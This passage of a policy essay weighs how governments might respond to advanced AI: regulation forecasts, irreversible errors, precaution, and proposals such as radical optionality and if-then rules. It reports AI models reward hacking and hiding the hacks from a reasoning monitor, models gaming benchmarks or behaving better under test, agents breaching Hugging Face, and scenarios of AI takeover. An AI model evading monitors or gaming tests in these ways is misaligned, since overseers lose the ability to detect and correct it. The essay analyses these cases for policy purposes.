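Estimates for 2026 were higher but still low. In late May, Polymarket bettors gave a federal AI safety law a 13 percent chance, though they had traded only about $99,000 on the question (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*). Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* also counts executive orders. Its 820 forecasters put the chance at 21 percent some time after the White House asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, put the same question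 at 26 percent.

The odds of regulation are higher over a longer period. In August 2025 Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a 35 percent chance that the federal government would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, or about 12 percent a year if the chance is the same every year. At that rate, the cumulative chance reaches almost 70 percent by the start of 2035, which is inside Barnett's range, although he was forecasting a narrower kind of rule. People who say regulation is coming and people who say it won't come this year may therefore agree more than they seem to.

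The problem is the delay, since at 12 percent a year the median wait from August 2025 is about five and a half years. In that time, task length would double around 15 times at METR's pace, about as many times as British infections doubled before the lockdown. The 12 percent rate may not stay constant, and a disaster could raise it suddenly.

### Whether the past is a fair sample

McConnell and 't Hart found that scholars neglect inaction, and the same neglect affects this forecast. Only about one in eight of the 2025 state bills passed, and a problem for which nobody drafted a bill leaves even less of a trace. Britain's bill is visible only because a party had promised it in writing. Any collection of famous cases therefore understates drift.

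The nuclear record has a more serious bias, because historians can study it only if they survived. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since 1955, the world would have had about a 49 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 2 percent a year, the chance would have been about 24 percent. We therefore can't tell from seventy-one years of survival whether the system was fairly safe or as likely as not to fail. This greatly weakens any claim that the Cold War proves piecemeal negotiation works. It matters less for a forecast of how institutions behave, since governments would probably have negotiated in the same piecemeal way whether or not Petrov had judged correctly.

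Definitions of incremental change can be too loose, and forecasting questions can be too narrow. Lindblom counted the creation of the Federal Reserve as incremental, and a definition that loose makes incrementalism hard to disprove. The Metaculus question, by contrast, requires a law or an executive order that places a new safety requirement on a private company. The directive that took two Anthropic models off the market was neither a law nor an executive order, so the question could resolve "no" for a year in which the government intervened in an AI company more forcefully than ever before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel survey with a more useful question, the probability that a major government restricts the release of an AI model.

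A testable version of the forecast might read as follows. By the end of 2028, neither the American federal government, the EU, China nor Britain will have passed a single law that covers the training, internal use, release and liability of frontier models together. None of them will have taken over a leading developer or joined a verified halt to AI development. Any new binding duties will cover only some of these subjects. Based on the record so far, the odds are probably about four to one that this forecast will prove correct.

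The same period can help distinguish the other models. If Congress responds to a disaster within six months by creating a power to stop releases, that would favour punctuated change. If it instead extends the states' reporting duties and adds such a power a few years later, that would favour incrementalism. If it has placed no binding duty on frontier developers by the end of 2028, drift will have best described its response.

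All of these odds depend on institutions still working roughly as they do now. Von Neumann warned that technical changes smaller than those he foresaw had transformed political relationships in ways nobody predicted. Partisan mutual adjustment seems especially vulnerable to such changes because it relies on officials needing the cooperation of people who object. A minister who needs 500 civil servants to carry out an order has to consider whether they will refuse. If AI agents can do most of the work, the minister can replace anyone who objects, and policy may then change in larger steps, with fewer people to correct mistakes. But AI could also strengthen some watchdogs, since a small advocacy group can use a model to read bills its staff don't have time to read.

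Governments might also keep muddling through while their decisions matter less. Burnham warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. If so, a few companies could develop several generations of models between one session of Parliament and the next. Ministers would still hold consultations and amend last year's rules. Lindblom's description of them would still be accurate, but it would explain less and less about what happened with AI.

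## Errors that cannot be corrected afterwards

If governments respond to AI piecemeal, much depends on whether they can recover from the mistakes they make along the way. The argument that they sometimes can't has three steps:

1. Trial and error works only if people can see an error, survive it and reverse the decision behind it.
2. Some errors with advanced AI may fail at least one of these tests.
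3. With those errors, muddling through may fail even if institutions act quickly.

The first premise is about reversing decisions, not undoing harm. Officials can learn from terrible losses as long as they can still change policy. The sedative thalidomide caused severe, irreversible birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, but governments could still take the drug off the market, and the United States tightened its drug-testing law in 1962.

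Acting faster doesn't necessarily make disaster less likely. Suppose each attempt to control a dangerous technology has a 30 percent chance of solving the problem, a 5 percent chance of causing an irrecoverable disaster and a 65 percent chance of doing neither, in which case officials try again. The chance that they eventually succeed is 30/35, or about 86 percent, and the chance of disaster is about 14 percent. Trying twice as often brings either result sooner but doesn't change the odds. Acting faster improves them only if the danger grows while officials wait.

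### Corrections that hide the error

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a correction that had made an error harder to see. Developers reward models for good results in training, and a model sometimes learns to earn the reward by a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without doing its job. Developers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer and often mention the shortcut there, so developers monitor the reasoning to catch it. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

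The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words about hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

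In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was a small run that did not contribute to any product, and Google caught the problem because it could check the solutions as well as the reasoning. A developer that could check only the reasoning would have missed it. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

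Sometimes nobody has built a test for the risk yet. Cheng points out that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable as evidence. Outsiders didn't know this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model learned in training to game the benchmark.

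In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are more optimistic that problems will be visible. They note that the misbehaviour of "rogue" agents became widely known while those agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

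The incidents of 2026 support them only up to a point, because an agent that covered its tracks well would not be among the known cases. Their better argument is that models get better at concealment gradually, so there should be many clumsy failures before any skilful ones. Developers lose that warning if training removes the clumsiness but not the failure, as it partly did in Google's run.

### Survival that depends on weak models

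The errors so far have been survivable, but safeguards may have contributed little to that. In their METR report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

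The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself relies partly on the models being weak. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

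A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safeguard works if the models were too weak to test it. Similarly, parents who keep bleach on a high shelf are relying on the child being too short to reach it, and they don't learn whether the child would leave the bottle alone after growing taller.

The models may be outgrowing this protection. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

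Failures of weak models are useful practice if the lessons carry over to strong ones. Some lessons probably do, such as the need to cut a test environment off from the internet, but others may not. A company that learns to catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning will have to find another method if cheating no longer shows up in later models' reasoning.

### Why decisions become hard to reverse

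In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge explained the second half of his dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once it is widely used, partly by entrenchment. Other technologies and habits adjust to the new one, so removing it means changing them too.

His example was lead in petrol. Oil companies added lead to stop engines from knocking. Carmakers then designed engines that needed such fuel, and oil companies built refineries to supply it. By the time governments were seriously worried about the lead's effect on children, they couldn't remove it without changing engines and refineries. The United States began cutting the lead content in the 1970s but did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

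Collingridge advised governments to choose options that are easy to monitor, quick to change and not too harmful if they turn out to be wrong, even if another option looks slightly better on current forecasts. He didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem.

A calculation shows how much reversibility can be worth. Suppose a new kind of AI agent has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 10 points a year for ten years, and a 10 percent chance of being harmful and doing 50 points of damage a year. A government can allow it now or spend the first of the ten years testing it. Either way, the government learns after a year whether the agent is harmful.

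| | Expected value of allowing it now | Expected value of testing it first |
|---|---|---|
| The government can withdraw it later | 85 | 81 |
| The government can't withdraw it | 40 | 81 |

The chance of harm is the same in both rows, but trying the agent out is better in the first and much worse in the second. Testing first works only if the tests can reveal the harm. If only real use can reveal it, the government loses a year and still has to take the risk, and the 81 in the second row falls to 36.

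Most AI is still in the first row. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, customers managed without them for 18 days. Managing without AI would be much harder in a country whose hospitals and ministries had dismissed the people who used to do the work. Rivalry also makes withdrawal harder, because a government that withdraws a system its military depends on gives an advantage to any rival that keeps its own. The clearest case in the second row is a powerful model whose developer has published the weights.

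### Arnold's slow failure

Raymond Arnold (2025) argues in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* that muddling through could go well for years and still end badly. He makes several assumptions that he considers much too optimistic: AI improves smoothly, experiments on systems of nearly human ability teach people useful things about stronger ones, the first superintelligent systems are somewhat kind, and society builds defences that can stop an AI from rapidly improving itself out of control. But in his scenario nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority is in charge.

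Even then, he expects most biological humans to die or die out within 10 to 80 years. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify. Some will try to take as many resources as they can, and their descendants will inherit this tendency. While unclaimed resources remain, kinder systems give up little by leaving the Earth alone. Once those resources run out, the systems that take more outgrow the ones that hold back. Because digital minds think much faster than people, they could go through thousands of years of cultural change in a few years.

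A small group can be enough. Suppose it starts with one millionth of all resources and doubles its holdings every year while everyone else's stay the same. After 10 years it has only about a thousandth as much as everyone else, which might not look alarming. After 20 years it has as much as everyone else combined.

Arnold concludes that there is no safe muddling through "without perfect safeguards", though he calls this a moderately confident guess. The safeguards would have to be powerful enough to stop every runaway competitor and wise enough to allow changes nobody has thought of yet. A coalition of AIs might build them, but only while those who still care about anything beyond growth are strong enough to prevail.

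One commenter questions whether humans would go extinct if they were outcompeted. If a region of space can be defended against any attack, humans would lose the rest of the universe but could keep their own part. Arnold thinks defence is unlikely to hold in the long run against whoever first takes the resources of whole galaxies. Neither has evidence about conflicts on that scale.

### The reply from 1712

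Another commenter asks what someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have done to help the technology turn out well. They might have foreseen trains and mills, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. A detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed, and any changes it did bring about would probably have made things worse.

This commenter writes, "I support muddling through only because I see no alternative," and doesn't claim that it will probably work. The commenter argues that a safeguard strong enough to control the future would be at least as dangerous, because it would need central power, and the people most likely to hold that power today seem cruel and unenlightened. An authoritarian world that nobody could escape would itself be an irreversible error.

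Arnold largely accepts the historical point, and lists communism among the failed attempts to steer the industrial revolution. In an earlier draft, he wrote simply that there was no safe muddling through. He added the condition about safeguards because society might plausibly muddle its way to them, and he admits that his own ideas for getting there also involve some kind of muddling. He still thinks people can reason ahead a little, and that anyone who saw the first steam train should have realised that everything was about to change.

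After this concession, the two sides disagree more about the deadline than about method. Arnold thinks trial and error has to produce a lasting safeguard before competition weakens those who want one. The commenter thinks nobody can yet see far enough ahead to design one, and that trying now could give the wrong people permanent power.

Safeguards against an irrecoverable disaster have to keep improving, but they never have to be perfect. A steady risk of 1 percent a year makes such a disaster almost certain in the long run, but if the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, the chance of never having one is about 82 percent.

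Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, argues that misalignment will probably either grow or shrink as AI systems help build their successors. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink by investing in existing methods, but regards the question as open.

Barak also describes how restrictions could contribute to a disaster, even though each government would be reacting to a real danger. A terrorist attack that uses AI leads a frightened American government to keep all new models from the public, so that only the developers and national security agencies use the best ones. Rumours about the models' powers spread, China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first because it believes it has a brief advantage.

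### Luck and chaos

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made a hopeful case for what he called "success without dignity." He thought the chance of avoiding an AI takeover was above 10 percent even if the communities and research fields that study the danger hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. In his view, most successful human ventures look messy up close, and badly flawed safeguards may still prevent harm.

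In Karnofsky's story, systems of roughly human ability prove fairly easy to align. Companies use simple checks, such as rewarding some AIs for finding dangers in others. Safe systems then greatly outnumber unsafe ones, do much of the research on controlling stronger models and help show governments the danger. One of the checks would train models on their own internal states. Karnofsky acknowledged that this might only teach them to disguise those states, but he thought that might be too difficult for a system of human ability. Google's result concerned written reasoning, which is easier to alter than internal states, so it doesn't settle the matter, but it makes his worry look reasonable.

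Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also assumes that developers learn to align useful systems approximately. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), he thinks this partial success could be part of the problem. In his scenario, the systems are reliable enough to give a company or country a huge advantage, but the alignment methods don't extend to superintelligence, which arrives six months to three years later. At least three developers are within six months of one another, and war, misuse, power grabs and loss of control all become serious possibilities at about the same time. Everyone's decisions are understandable given the pressure they are under, but eventually one of the dangers turns into a catastrophe. He presents this as his median scenario for how a catastrophe would happen, not as his median forecast for AI.

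The two forecasts are partly compatible. Karnofsky considered only AI takeover, and a chance of avoiding it somewhat above 10 percent still allows a large chance of failure. Hobbhahn includes disasters that people would cause with obedient AI, and having more safe systems than unsafe ones does little to prevent those.

Karnofsky and Hobbhahn differ more over time and competition. Karnofsky thought even a few months between human-level and much stronger AI could be enough for AI researchers to do a great deal of safety work. Hobbhahn expects competing companies and governments to spend much of that time racing.

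They also make different assumptions about whether safeguards fail together, which greatly affects how much protection imperfect safeguards like Karnofsky's torn bednet provide. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. But suppose one year in 20 is a crisis in which people are so rushed that each safeguard fails half the time. The chance that all four fail in such a year is 1 in 16, which raises the average over all years to about 1 in 310.

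Events in 2026 lend some support to each of them. As Hobbhahn predicted, AI agents misbehaved regularly, companies kept deploying them and the United States passed no major law on frontier safety. He also thought it extremely unlikely that any company would voluntarily pause, but Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed one kind of training to improve safety. These were not full pauses, but they suggest that incidents can still change what companies do.

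In the comments on Hobbhahn's essay, a reader objected that a misaligned AI would probably cause a serious accident first, and that dozens of deaths in one incident would alarm the public enough to change everything. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life might look small beside the benefits of AI by then. The reader conceded that the response would be hard to predict, since French voters had accepted the risk of nuclear accidents and German and Italian voters had not.

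### Trial and error with precautions

Morone and Woodhouse considered a version of this problem in a study of five hazards, first published in 1986. They argued that the United States had avoided a catastrophe partly through deliberate testing, but also because regulators had taken precautions at the start and combined them with trial and error.

| Hazard | Early precaution | What followed |
|---|---|---|
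| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments in 1974. Federal guidelines of 1976 banned six kinds of experiment and required secure laboratories or weakened bacteria for others | Tests and experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared, and officials relaxed the rules |
| Nuclear power | Strong buildings around reactors, and sites away from large cities | Larger reactors made the buildings less reliable against the worst accidents, so regulators relied more on preventing a meltdown |
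| Toxic chemicals | From 1976, a general duty to notify the government before making a new chemical | Officials screened the new chemicals and chose the most worrying ones for further testing |
| Damage to the ozone layer | A ban in 1978 on most aerosol sprays that used chlorofluorocarbons | Scientists kept revising their estimates of the damage |
| Global warming | Nothing comparable, because it would have meant burning less fuel | Mostly research |

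Morone and Woodhouse drew several strategies from these cases. Regulators should protect against the worst possible outcome at the beginning and err on the side of caution when uncertain. They should test the most serious risks first, and tighten or relax the precautions as they learn. This is still trial and error, but the precautions limit how bad an error can be.

When officials wrote the genetic engineering guidelines, nobody knew whether altered bacteria could cause an epidemic. The officials required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Some experiments had to use bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would probably do no harm. Scientists could then run most experiments and learn from them without first proving them safe.

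At Three Mile Island in 1979, part of the nuclear reactor's core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable building. The accidents and reactor designs also differed in other ways, but American regulators had a much better chance to learn from their accident because they had decided long before it to require containment buildings.

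Their survey is less reassuring about expensive precautions. A ban on spray cans was fairly cheap because people could use pumps and roll-ons. Restricting fossil fuels would have affected nearly the whole economy, and governments did far less, even though carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere for a very long time.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distrusted this emphasis on precaution. In his earlier research on American budgets, he had found much the same small, piecemeal adjustments that Lindblom described. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) from resilience (coping with dangers after they appear and recovering from them).

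Wildavsky argued that forbidding people to try anything not yet proved safe also stops them from discovering safer things. A new drug can harm some patients and save others, so a regulator who blocks it prevents some deaths but is responsible for others. Societies also become safer as they grow richer and learn more, so a precaution that slows growth also harms people, though they are harder to identify.

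A government that relies on anticipation can also prepare for the wrong disasters. Suppose experts list 50 possible disasters, only one will happen, and the government can afford to prepare for five. If it can't tell which are more likely, it has a one in ten chance of preparing for the one that happens. Money, skilled people and spare hospital beds can help with whichever disaster comes, including one that wasn't on the list.

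Wildavsky accepted anticipation when people understand both the danger and the remedy well, as they do with many familiar diseases. His argument is weakest for a danger that people understand poorly and cannot recover from, because they know too little to anticipate it well and resilience depends on being able to recover. Morone and Woodhouse's approach seems better for such cases, because it uses containment to make errors survivable so that people can learn from them.

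### What carries over to AI

Barak recommends several measures that Wildavsky would probably have liked. Earlier detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment would help against an attack planned with AI or a natural pandemic. Cheap AI security staff could help hospitals and city governments that can't afford human staff. These measures make misuse more survivable without anyone having to predict which model will be misused. They would help much less against AI systems that could interfere with the recovery.

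Kapoor and Narayanan also want defences against specific risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, but they put more weight on controlling agents directly. They believe known control methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, where hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet. In their view, the AI equivalent of a secure laboratory already existed, but OpenAI hadn't used it well enough. They expect future agents to need better methods, and think control will keep up only if companies invest enough in it.

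AI may follow the history of reactors more closely than that of genetic engineering. Officials relaxed the rules on altered bacteria because the danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared, and the bacteria didn't become more capable. Reactors did become more powerful, and a building that could contain the worst accident in a small reactor might not contain the worst accident in a large one. Similarly, a developer that tests a safeguard on this year's model can't be sure it will work on next year's.

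Unlike bacteria, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. A run of good results could therefore mislead officials into relaxing a precaution. Regulators need to know that the tests still work before they count good results as evidence of safety.

The government also had more leverage over genetic engineering than it has over frontier AI. Its guidelines bound researchers who depended on federal grants, and many companies followed them voluntarily. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, and a precaution that delays a model may help a rival.

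Precautions can also reduce learning. Barak argues that wide public release has improved people's understanding of AI's risks and that failures can more easily go unnoticed in closed settings. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI overlooked for about two months, supports the point about closed settings. But public release doesn't remove that danger, since developers use and test a model internally before releasing it.

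The methods of Morone and Woodhouse carry over best where a developer can isolate a system, limit what it can do and check the results in more than one way. They carry over poorly to publishing a powerful model's weights, because the developer can't tighten the precautions afterwards. Somebody also has to decide in advance which experiments could lead to an irreversible mistake. The 1976 guidelines named six kinds of experiment, whereas the American state laws on frontier AI define a catastrophe by its deaths and costs, and leave developers to work out which of their activities might cause one.

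## Ways to make institutions adjust faster and better

Deciding in advance which mistakes would be irreversible takes more foresight than successive limited comparisons normally involve. Lindblom came to accept that officials need some foresight. In 1979 he recommended strategic analysis, in which they choose their shortcuts deliberately, for example by planning a series of trials or clearing one bottleneck at a time, but he gave little guidance on which shortcuts suit which problem. He also wanted some speculative, even utopian, thinking about distant futures alongside the small comparisons, which would help officials who look only at policies close to the present one.

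### A wide look before a close one

In a 1967 article, Etzioni proposed a more definite procedure called mixed scanning. He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras. One covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other takes close-ups of whatever looks unusual in the first camera's pictures.

Suppose an AI testing agency has 100 staff-weeks a year and a list of 30 possible dangers, one of which is real. A close study takes 20 staff-weeks, so the agency can do five. If it picks five dangers at random, it has a one in six chance of studying the real one. If it first spends a week on each of the 30, it has time for only three close studies. But if those quick looks put the real danger among the top three 70 percent of the time, the agency has a 70 percent chance of studying it.

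Etzioni also wanted officials to take the cheap, reversible steps of a big decision first, and to repeat the wide review at set intervals even when all seems well. A fixed schedule is a good way to counter the fixation on one indicator that Jones and Baumgartner described. But a scheduled review won't reveal a danger that nobody knows how to test for, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill at controlling its written reasoning. Officials also have to recognise which decisions deserve a wide review, and this can be hard. For example, the AI Act's exemption for research probably looked routine when legislators wrote it.

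### Small steps that are hard to undo

Some good policies fail because the next government repeals them. *Overcoming the Tragedy of Super Wicked Problems* (Levin, Cashore, Bernstein and Auld, 2012) addresses this difficulty in climate policy. It defines a problem as "super wicked" if time is running out, the people trying to solve it also help cause it, no central authority is strong enough to deal with it, and governments irrationally discount the future. AI arguably qualifies, since the companies that warn most about advanced systems are also building them, and no world authority can stop these companies.

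Levin and colleagues recommend taking small steps and asking what will make a policy hard to reverse from the start, what will deepen its support over time and what will bring in new supporters. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 worked roughly this way. It guaranteed anyone who installed solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, so each installation added an owner who would object to repeal.

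This advice conflicts with keeping decisions reversible. Levin and colleagues want to entrench policies on purpose, while Collingridge warned against the kind of entrenchment that kept lead in petrol. Suppose a policy does 10 points of good if it is right and 10 points of harm if it is wrong. If repeal is easy, a wrong policy is removed before it does lasting harm, but a hostile government also repeals a right policy half the time. If repeal is hard, the policy stays whether it is right or wrong. Making repeal hard is then better only if officials are more than two-thirds sure the policy is right. Given how quickly experts changed their minds about alignment research in training data, officials can be that sure of few detailed AI rules.

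Officials can, to some extent, make a policy both lasting and adjustable by making some parts harder to change than others. German governments cut the guaranteed price for new solar panels as panels got cheaper, but kept their promises to existing owners. For AI, a legislature could make a testing agency hard to abolish but leave its tests easy to revise. American policy has lacked such protection. The right to opt out of federal agencies' AI systems lasted about a year, and hardly anyone had come to depend on it.

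### Radical optionality

In finance, an option is a right to do something later without any duty to do it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to have as many options as possible for dealing with advanced AI. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They think governments should avoid overregulation for now and quickly build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Their case rests on four assumptions:

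1. Within ten years, AI may cause a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm will come of them, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with that much military importance will need some government oversight.
4. The capacity for oversight takes years to build, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

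A preview version listed a fifth, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. The argument for building capacity works without it. But Winter and Bullock rely on a similar idea when they argue against strict rules now, that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run.

The fourth assumption matters most, because if it were false, governments could wait. Winter and Bullock point out that an agency must recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and obtain powers that are both flexible and lawful. They don't measure how long this takes, but the AI Act's missing standards and late national authorities support their point.

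Each of their main measures addresses a weakness in how governments now respond.

| Measure | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Regular confidential reports from developers to a federal agency | Officials learn about problems late |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Often only the developer has the evidence |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Rules stay the same while AI changes |
| Government testing, and support for outside evaluators | Officials can't tell whether an alarming report is new |
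| Security standards for model weights | Nobody can reverse a theft |
| Faster hiring, and a reserve of experts to call on in an emergency | Agencies have duties but too few people to carry them out |
| No broad override of state laws before a federal rule exists | Congress could remove the states' rules and put nothing in their place |

Some of these measures would take companies very little effort. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by Winter and Bullock's account, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

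California's SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection only to employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer who happened to notice a danger might not qualify. A bipartisan Senate bill would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to the appropriate agency, even if the company has broken no law, which matters because releasing a dangerous model is often legal.

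The strategy is "radical" mainly in its spending. Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes justify almost unlimited public spending, so long as the measures don't slow innovation. They also expect a better-informed government to act less heavy-handedly in an emergency. The restrictions of June 2026, two months after they published the essay, are a good example of what they hope to avoid. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could write the same demonstration code, an agency with its own tests could have found that out before the government barred foreigners from Fable 5.

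### Drafting measures before a crisis

Testing helps officials judge a shock, but they also need a sensible response to it. Watney wants people to draft legislation, work out how to implement it, and get to know the officials who will matter before a policy window opens. Otherwise, he warns, legislators will choose from whatever proposals already exist, including symbolic laws and rules that industry has written.

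This would make sudden bursts less narrow as well as less hasty. A draft prepared in a quiet year can cover both biological weapons and cyberattacks, even if it takes a cyberattack to get it passed. Preparation doesn't guarantee quality, though. The Patriot Act passed quickly partly because officials had some of its surveillance provisions ready, including some Congress had earlier declined to pass.

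Watney also proposes several new institutions. One would impartially investigate AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Another, a "frontier capabilities observatory", would spend heavily on computing to test, under carefully controlled conditions, how far the strongest models can be pushed on dangerous tasks. Defenders would learn early what ordinary users might be able to do later, which would give them more time to prepare. He also suggests giving two or three organisations the same mission but different methods, which fits Bendor's finding that several independent attempts improve the odds of success.

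He wants both parties to support these institutions, so that a new government revises them instead of dismantling them. Levin and colleagues recommend something similar, but his proposal protects the institution rather than any particular rule.

### The American testing centre

The body Watney most wants to strengthen is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, before taking its current name.

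Watney's figure of $84 million a year matches an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, of the cost of all the centre's tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. About $25 million would go to developing tests and standards, $14 million to running tests and following AI progress, $10 million to sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The rest would pay for managers, support staff, contractors and computing. Most actual and proposed budgets are far smaller.

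| Budget | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| What the centre gets from Congress | $10 million |
| IFP's count for 2026, including part of a loan | About $15 million |
| A House bill, for 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's minimal version of the centre | $26 million |
| The president's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's fully equipped version | $84 million |
| An amendment to the House bill, withdrawn | $100 million |
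| The same share of government spending as Britain's institute gets | $850 million |

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would only authorise the money, which Congress would have to appropriate separately. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels for 2027 as unsettled, with temporary funding due to run out on 11 December.

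The idea has support across the political spectrum. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, also calls for more funding and for protecting the centre's work from political turnover. This supports Watney's view that inertia, rather than opposition, keeps the budget small.

### How existing rules are updated

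Many AI rules already include a way to change them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares four prominent examples. The last column of the table adds what happened afterwards.

| Framework | How officials can update it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| American voluntary framework for managing AI risk, January 2023 | Regular reviews, with public comment | Officials added a supplement on generative AI in 2024 |
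| China's interim measures on generative AI, August 2023 | A general AI law was likely to replace them | The government dropped the law from its 2025 plan |
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Agencies had wide discretion, and a president could change or revoke it | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, August 2024 | The Commission can change some provisions itself, and standards and a code of practice fill in details | Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 |

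The two largest changes came from a new president in the United States and an ordinary amending law in the EU, not from scheduled reviews of the evidence.

Letting an agency revise a definition is faster than passing another law. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold in the statute would have required another bill, while an agency with authority over the threshold could have revised it directly. But legislators probably put the figure in the bill to assure small companies that the law would never cover them, and they couldn't give that assurance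 if an agency could change the figure.

Under SB 53, which became law, a state department must recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. In the EU, the Commission can revise the computing threshold for general-purpose models, but it can't decide to regulate companies instead of models. Winter and Bullock note that regulating models has already caused confusion about when a modified model counts as a new one.

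Kolt and colleagues find that none of the four frameworks specifies what information would bring about a change. The EU's AI Act, for example, names factors to consider when adding a use of AI to the high-risk list or removing one, such as harm that the use has already caused, but it doesn't say how much harm would justify a change.

They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because nobody can list every contingency in advance, and an open-ended standard lets officials respond to surprises. But it also lets them wait indefinitely for better evidence. Where harm can spread quickly from one system to another, Kolt and colleagues think regulators should act on incomplete information, such as interim results from testers who try to make a model misbehave.

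The argument for acting early is that the cost of delay can grow exponentially, while the cost of early action usually grows steadily. Suppose extra safeguards cost $10 million a month, and a fault does $1 million of damage in the first month and twice as much each month after that. Over six months, the safeguards cost $60 million and the damage comes to $63 million, which is about the same. Over ten months, the safeguards cost $100 million and the damage exceeds $1 billion. An institution can therefore afford a short wait for evidence but not a long one. The result would be different for a fault that doesn't spread.

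### A rule with a stated trigger

Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Suppose a legislature wants developers to keep AI agents off the open internet during testing once the agents become dangerous hackers. Officials measure hacking ability by a time horizon like METR's. They judge that serious danger begins at 40 hours and assume that the horizon doubles every 131 days. To have the remedy in place by then, they need

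trigger = 40 hours / 2^(L/T)

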